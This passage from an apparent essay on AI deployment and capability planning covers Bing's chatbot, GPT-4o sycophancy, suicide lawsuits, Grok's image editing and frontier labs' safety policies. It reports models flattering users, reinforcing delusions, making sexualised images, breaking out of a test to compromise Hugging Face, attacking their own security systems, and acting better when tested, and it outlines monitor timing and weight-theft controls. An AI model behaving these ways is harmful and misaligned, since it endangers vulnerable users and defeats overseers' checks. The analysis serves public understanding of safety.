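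A separate $25 billion New Mexico judgment against Meta, easily confused with these cases, mainly concerns false statements about users' privacy (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users about*, Schuettler, 2026). Meta said it would appeal that judgment too.

In the second stage of the New Mexico child-safety case, the judge compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. On that comparison, a platform that works as intended still does harm, and more of it as it grows. The judge ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (Ortutay, 2026), an early report on the states' deal, lists similar measures, including daily time limits, no push notifications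 during school hours, and less prominent "like" counts. Most of these measures change the product, though the deal also requires better age checks and content controls.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in Oakland that the company put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. Even Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta Should Understand What* (2026), which warns against celebrating the verdicts, agrees that Meta put growth before safety.

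Liability can change a company's plans by making it pay for harm that would otherwise fall on other people. In Myanmar, Facebook would have paid for extra reviewers, while the Rohingya bore most of the harm from having too few. A company that counted only its own costs could therefore choose weak safeguards even with a perfect forecast. The American cases may change that incentive for features such as endless feeds if the verdicts survive appeal. They put much less pressure on companies to hire enough reviewers, because Section 230 still protects companies from most claims over what users post.

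## What happened when chatbots spread faster than their makers planned?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The programmer Willison (2023) quotes this account from The Atlantic, which also reports that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise the launch had happened.

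OpenAI had some reason to expect little from ChatGPT. According to an account quoted by Willison (2025), it had decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot in favour of versions for particular fields, and changed its mind only after those failed to catch on with its own staff. Business Insider reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder, later wrote that the team had expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4, a stronger, unreleased model. Staff already knew the GPT-3.5 series that ChatGPT's model came from, so they had a fair idea of how capable it was, but they misjudged how many people would want to talk to it. Jan Leike, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review a few months later that the company had been surprised and was trying to catch up.

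Other companies hurried too. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" in December, and on 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot called Bard. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers in 169 countries. After a week, 71% of them had given its AI-written answers a thumbs up. But Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts from that month, reports that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies in a tone its designers had not intended. *Bing Unbound*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one conversation in which its replies declared love for a New York Times reporter and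 insisted that the reporter's marriage was loveless.

Microsoft offered two explanations: the model can lose track of which question it is answering in a very long conversation, and it tends to match the user's tone. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a few hostile or romantic replies make more of them likely.

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. Most people found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit barely affected most users. Microsoft could also impose it without first understanding the fault. Some users wanted long conversations, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 per day.

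Microsoft had designed Bing's chatbot as a search tool, and people who search usually ask a few questions and leave. But some conversations lasted two hours, and Microsoft admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment". Although 71% of testers approved of the chatbot, this was weak evidence about how it would handle long conversations, because they were rating answers to searches and most conversations were short.

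### The GPT-4o update

By spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most conversations. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

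The cause lay in the last stage of training. OpenAI has the model write answers to a prompt, scores them on several *reward signals*, such as whether they are correct, safe and helpful, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

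Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Some invented numbers show how changes can favour flattery only in combination. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 6 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If feedback gets 30% of the weight, the frank answer still wins, by 7.4 to 6.9. Now suppose another change, such as letting the model remember more about each user, adds one point to flattering answers. Without the feedback signal, the frank answer still wins, by 8 to 7. But with both changes the flattering answer wins by 7.9 to 7.4, and training pushes the model towards it.

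OpenAI also tested the combined model, and the results looked good. Its offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, severe dangers such as bioweapons, and answers to high-stakes questions on topics like suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with everyone else, people seemed to like the update. That result should have provided little reassurance, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, which the test also measured.

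The best warning came from employees who talked to the model before launch, some of whom said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease should outweigh good test results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

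By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company has since promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when it cannot measure them well and the A/B tests look good.

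OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. By 2025 the company could count its users, as Facebook could in Myanmar, so it could no longer blame a surprising launch. But people had begun to rely on the product for something its tests barely covered. A chatbot's habit of flattering users is harmless when they are planning a holiday but could be dangerous when they want to stop taking medication.

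### From percentages to people

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the last column uses TechBriefly's (2025) figure of 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Per million users | Among 800 million users |
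|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1.2 million |

Suppose ChatGPT responds badly to one in a thousand of the people who show signs of suicidal planning. With a million users, that would be one or two people a week, and with 800 million it would be 1,200. A failure rate that seems acceptable for a research preview may therefore be unacceptable for a product that a tenth of the world uses.

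These figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many in distress. Some may turn to a chatbot because they already feel desperate, and it might help them, harm them or make no difference. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions.

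The counts are also uncertain. OpenAI's systems look for signs in conversations and do not diagnose anyone. When a condition is rare, even a good detector may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Wrongly flagging one user in 10,000 would add 80,000 people a week to the count. The systems also miss people who hide their distress. Adding the rows together would count some users more than once, and multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one could do the same, since many of the same people may appear week after week.

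OpenAI published the estimates together with evidence of improvement. In the company's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, a new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go badly, so the remaining 9% is not ChatGPT's failure rate with suicidal users in general. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on such conversations found that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers. Any two clinicians reached the same verdict on an answer 71% to 77% of the time.

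### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that spring. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the case the first of its kind against the company. Adam first used ChatGPT for help with homework. According to the complaint, he later mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times, sometimes offering crisis resources but often not. Fortune (2025) also reports that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.

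If that last figure is right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger, but the company had no adequate response to it. Better detection would have helped little unless it triggered some action, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents of concerns about a teenager's safety.

OpenAI disputes the family's account. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the complaint quotes Adam's conversations selectively and that the full record includes difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. LexisNexis reports that in court the company blamed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", among other things. OpenAI could foresee that users would discuss suicide, since its description of its safety checks in May 2025 included questions about it. It may have been less prepared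 for someone who returned to the subject over several months. Bing's chatbot had already gone wrong in long conversations in 2023, and in October 2025 OpenAI was still working to make its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

A court order from February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Raine among the lawsuits that California judges are handling together. By December 2026 there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August and that Microsoft is also a defendant. The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death.

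The families' cases depend heavily on whether the law treats ChatGPT as a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective design even if it was careful. OpenAI says it is a service. If the courts agree, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which depend more on what the company should have foreseen.

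MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes lawsuits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. If the plaintiffs prove this, the release will look more like a decision to accept a known risk than a failure to foresee it.

One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its improvements. His family alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards dark philosophical ideas and did not end the conversation when he expressed suicidal thoughts. A single unproven case is weak evidence of how often the newer safeguards fail. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on the lawsuits. By then, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users.

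Federal courts have let some cases against chatbot companies continue. In 2025 a judge allowed most of a family's claims against Character.AI and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output. In April 2026 another judge refused to dismiss a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had argued that a similar case was already under way in a state court, so the ruling is little evidence of who was at fault, as The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains. OpenAI is also asking a court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

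State governments have taken a different approach. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also of collecting children's data without proper consent. By challenging the safety claims, a state can focus on what OpenAI told the public and may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

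### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs in response to a few words. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. According to Computer Weekly, the group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Some victims were children, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

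Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Newswav reports that X then limited image editing to paying users and blocked pictures of real people in underwear or swimwear where such images are illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images on the morning of 15 January. Five months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit images on the platform.

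Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, suggested that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes produce unexpected results, but a user who makes a plain request and gets what they asked for has not hacked anything. Other "nudification" apps had existed for years, so xAI could have seen the danger without forecasting Grok's popularity. That popularity made the danger worse because X's users could create an image and show it to a large audience on the same platform.

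The consequences were still unfolding at the end of 2026. In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new rule or should have enforced its existing ones.

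### Can developers learn safely by releasing gradually?

Many developers defend early release as part of *iterative deployment*. They put a system into use while it is still fairly weak, fix the problems that appear, and then release a stronger version or admit more users. Supporters also argue that this gives the public time to adapt. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that developing a product like Bing "can't be done solely in the lab", and OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o rollback that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

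Users find things testers miss. Suppose a chatbot does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. A laboratory that runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a public service with ten million conversations a day, it should happen about ten times a day. Users are also more varied than testers and want things that nobody at the company thought of.

Bing is the best example in favour of using a public release to find faults. A limited group found the fault within days, little harm resulted, and Microsoft had a quick remedy. Microsoft said that such long conversations would not typically have come up in internal testing. But a company can easily pay a few people to talk to a chatbot for two hours. Microsoft's testers could have found the problem but probably did not think to look for it. Now that developers know long conversations can cause problems,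 they have no good reason to leave that test to the public.

The GPT-4o update is a less convincing example because OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, which would not be possible with a bridge. However, the rollout was not gradual, since the update went from a small A/B test to all users in two days. OpenAI's plan to let volunteers try some future versions early may help, but those volunteers may not resemble people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

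Grok's image editing does not support the defence at all, because a tester could have found the problem in a minute, and taking down an image does not retrieve the copies other people have saved.

A small trial also cannot reveal a modest increase in a rare harm. Suppose an update raises the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.077%. If 100,000 people try the new version and 100,000 keep the old one, OpenAI should expect about 77 cases in the first group and 70 in the second. Chance often produces a difference that large. After a full release to 800 million people, the same increase would mean 56,000 more cases every week.

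OpenAI would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard. That is a very large trial, but the two groups together are only 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users. During a one-week trial, the update would produce about 170 extra cases, instead of the 56,000 it would produce if all weekly users received it. A company with so many users can therefore release an update to enough people to detect a rare harm while still limiting that harm.

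The trial works only if the company measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but did not test for it before launches. It added such tests to its standard safety testing that October. A one-week trial would also miss harm that takes months to develop, as the Raines say happened with their son. OpenAI could keep a small share of users on the older version for several months and compare the groups, but it would have to wait for the results before giving everyone else the update. Few companies will want to wait that long when a rival can respond to a successful product in ten weeks.

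## How capable a model do AI developers plan for?

The makers of ChatGPT and Bing misjudged how many people would use their products and how they would use them. Developers of frontier models also have to judge how dangerous a model's abilities are, including whether it could break into well-protected computers or help someone make a biological weapon. They judge this by testing, which is much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

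A model may fail a test because the task is beyond it, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI therefore tests a version of the model that rarely refuses and gives it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

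### When tests cannot rule out a danger

Some developers have adopted a policy of acting as though a model has a dangerous capability unless they can rule it out. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, required stronger safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold and for any model the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one.

The "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to skip safeguards, so poor testing counts against them. If safeguards instead depended on proof of danger, the staff who want them would have to find that proof, and a company could avoid the expense of safeguards by testing less.

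Nobody can rule out a capability with certainty, so a developer needs a cut-off probability. Suppose that leaving out necessary safeguards does fifty times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones. By the newsvendor's reasoning, the safeguards are worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. The developer can treat the danger as ruled out only if the chance is below that.

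One good test may not be enough. Suppose the developer starts with a 30% suspicion that the model is dangerous, and the test catches 80% of dangerous models without ever flagging a harmless one. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is still

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

A second, independent test of the same quality would lower the developer's suspicion to just under 2%. A developer that started with a 60% suspicion would need three such tests. Real tests are seldom independent, since the same poor instructions can spoil all of them. Developers should therefore expect trouble showing that their models are below a threshold some time before one crosses it. Anthropic (2026), for example, reported in February that it was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out one of its thresholds for AI that can do AI research. It judged that its newest model had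 not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

Taken too far, the rule would justify preparing for anything, because nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered capabilities. OpenAI limits the rule by tracking only capabilities that could plausibly cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These limits partly answer Thorstad's objection to dramatic scenarios that nobody has argued for. But OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for gets more research and weaker protection.

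### OpenAI plans for "High" and gets "Critical"

In capture-the-flag contests, competitors break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. That is a very large rise for three months, though the second model was a version for programmers, which may account for part of the difference. Contest puzzles are also poor evidence about attacks on well-defended companies.

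That December OpenAI announced that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'" capability in cybersecurity. This was a conservative baseline. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, summarised here for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|---|
| High | Carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws | Strong security during development, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use |
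| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

The assumption soon proved sensible. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the next level, Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the opinions of experts. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Earlier that week,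 according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI staff had told a security conference that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security.

The slowdown went beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by rewards) on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold and tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. Fortune also wrote that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical risk, but at that point the company was still saying only that Astra might pose one.

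OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical, the first to receive that designation. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On this test, Astra far outperformed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

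OpenAI acted on suspicion 25 days before the finding was confirmed. If it had waited, it could have spent most of August training and testing a Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one.

But OpenAI placed looser limits on a suspected Critical model than its framework requires for a confirmed one. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. While Astra's status was uncertain, OpenAI paused much of the work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It then confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced in the same post that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI can argue that it followed its framework, because by then it had safeguards it considered adequate. A strict "cannot rule out" rule would have required the halt on 7 August.

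There is some evidence that the new safeguards work. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring the more tests OpenAI ran. If it ran 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats this ability as likely to grow.

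### The gap inside the laboratory

OpenAI's December 2025 plan was mostly about customers. It described training models to refuse harmful requests, detecting abuse, and giving trusted security researchers wider access. But in 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented this.

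Before August, OpenAI focused its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and its main reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every training and test run in which a model could use tools, for example to run code. Its 2025 framework had warned that a model skilled at hacking might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relied on to track all other risks. OpenAI had foreseen the danger, and its assumption about capability was reasonable for the first half of 2026, but it had not protected every place where that capability could do harm. The planners of Castle Bravo similarly allowed for a large enough explosion but misjudged where the debris would go.

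Drills can expose such gaps. When OpenAI introduced its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, it promised regular safety drills to test its procedures against commercial pressure. A drill that began with a model misbehaving during a routine test could have shown staff which runs nobody was monitoring.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This applies the "cannot rule out" rule to a single event. An AI agent could still do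 a lot of damage in that hour. For Astra's release, OpenAI planned monitors that stop suspicious activity automatically.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. If a third of a company's computing went to monitored work, its total computing bill would rise by about 7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring.

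In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, and most of the document dated from 2023.

### Anthropic's early safeguards

Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" rule to a whole model in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, but adopted them anyway. These safeguards are meant to stop people from stealing the model or using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Anthropic had warned that a model in the near future might.

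Under ASL-3, automated filters check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with such weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. One limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and an intruder could send out only 10 megabytes a second, copying them would take about 28 hours, and staff might notice the theft in that time.

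Adopting ASL-3 by mistake would have done little harm. The filters might block some legitimate questions, but Anthropic could remove them if it later found that the model was less capable than it feared. Adopting ASL-3 too late could have led to weapons advice or stolen weights that nobody could take back. Starting early also let Anthropic improve the safeguards before it was sure it needed them.

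ASL-3 also has a design load, because Anthropic intends it to withstand skilled attackers who do not work for a government. On 14 May 2025, the month it adopted the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that weapons advice was more likely to spread widely through a trick that defeats the filters than through a stolen model. That is plausible, but a company that can change its own standard can meet it either by strengthening its safeguards or by narrowing the standard.

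### Why Anthropic gave up firm promises

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. Anthropic built its policy on such commitments in 2023. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and with stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

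Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected its thresholds to be much clearer. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

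Under the "cannot rule out" rule, that uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to keep its own filters, but it was a weak argument for asking governments to restrict every company. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but by then the American government was more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for much stronger models. The research organisation RAND has judged that its highest level of security for model weights, meant to stop the world's most capable attackers, is "currently not possible".

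Anthropic also argues that a company can make the world less safe by pausing alone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined chance of 5.9%. If one of them stops and nothing else changes, the combined chance falls to 4.0%. But the rivals may become more dangerous, perhaps because they gain customers and influence while the careful company's safety research falls behind. If each rival's chance rose above about 3%, the combined chance would be higher than before the pause. This could happen, but nobody has measured the effect, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an obvious reason to believe in it.

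In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, welcomes the regular risk reports that the new policy requires, but points out that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it will not keep. That is a good reason to admit the problem, but the public still loses a promise that might have restrained Anthropic when the danger was greatest.

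The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development in some situations. One is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, delaying as long as necessary unless it comes to believe that it has lost its lead. Another situation is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, which Anthropic must then match. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

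This reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic had to add safeguards when it was unsure about Claude Opus 4 but does not have to delay when it is unsure about its competitors. Companies closely guard information about unreleased models, so Anthropic may seldom have the evidence that would require it to delay. OpenAI also has an escape clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. But OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

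Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. One revision clarified that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it to. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

### A threshold met in advance

Under Version 3.4, the threshold for automated AI research is reached if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also reached if the company sees or expects progress at twice the normal rate, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold.

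On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier report covers a single model, while the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

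Anthropic was therefore planning for models that it did not yet have, which is more cautious than waiting until it cannot rule out a capability in a model it has already built. METR, an outside evaluator, thought Anthropic might have acted sooner. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment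 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster.

When OpenAI slowed down in August, Anthropic said that it did not need to. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Pausing general release limits what the public can do with a new model, but does less about the danger from automated research, which begins inside the company. OpenAI's experience that summer had shown that a model can do harm before release.

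### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from April 2025, Google DeepMind stated its planning assumptions more explicitly than either of those companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental work.

| Assumption | What DeepMind does about it |
|---|---|
| Developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way | Works on safeguards for systems trained much like today's |
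| AI can go beyond human ability | Uses AI to help people supervise systems that outperform them |
| Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible | Prefers safeguards that it could add quickly to existing training methods |
| AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up research again | Prepares to give AI more of the safety work, since people may have little time to react |
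| General ability will rise without large jumps as computing power and research effort grow | Tests its methods on each generation and plans for the next few |

The middle three assumptions resemble those Yudkowsky wanted designers to make, since each prepares for AI that is stronger or arrives sooner than a modest forecast would suggest. The first and last instead limit what the plan has to withstand. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that if AI jumped in one step from a chatbot to a system that could replace all human labour, they would expect a serious problem they had not foreseen. They think progress has been smooth enough to make such a jump unlikely.

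Smooth progress can still be fast. DeepMind assumes that ability will keep pace with computing power and research effort, which could grow very quickly if AI took over much of the research. A company could then go through several generations of models in a few months without any single large jump. The jump in OpenAI's contest scores does not contradict this assumption, because the scores measure one skill and the assumption is about general ability.

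Planning only a few generations ahead is reasonable, since safeguards designed for a system that nobody understands may be useless. But it works only if the developer pauses long enough at each generation to learn from it and prepare for the next. OpenAI went from its first model at the High level in cybersecurity to its first at the Critical level in about seven months, and its framework did not keep up.

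### OpenAI's older plans for extreme success

OpenAI had once planned for a much stronger system. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said it chose the more difficult target because it was very unsure how fast AI would develop. The team hoped to build an AI researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work.

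OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after forming it, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI had chosen a very cautious baseline but, by Leike's account, did not give the team the resources to prepare for it.

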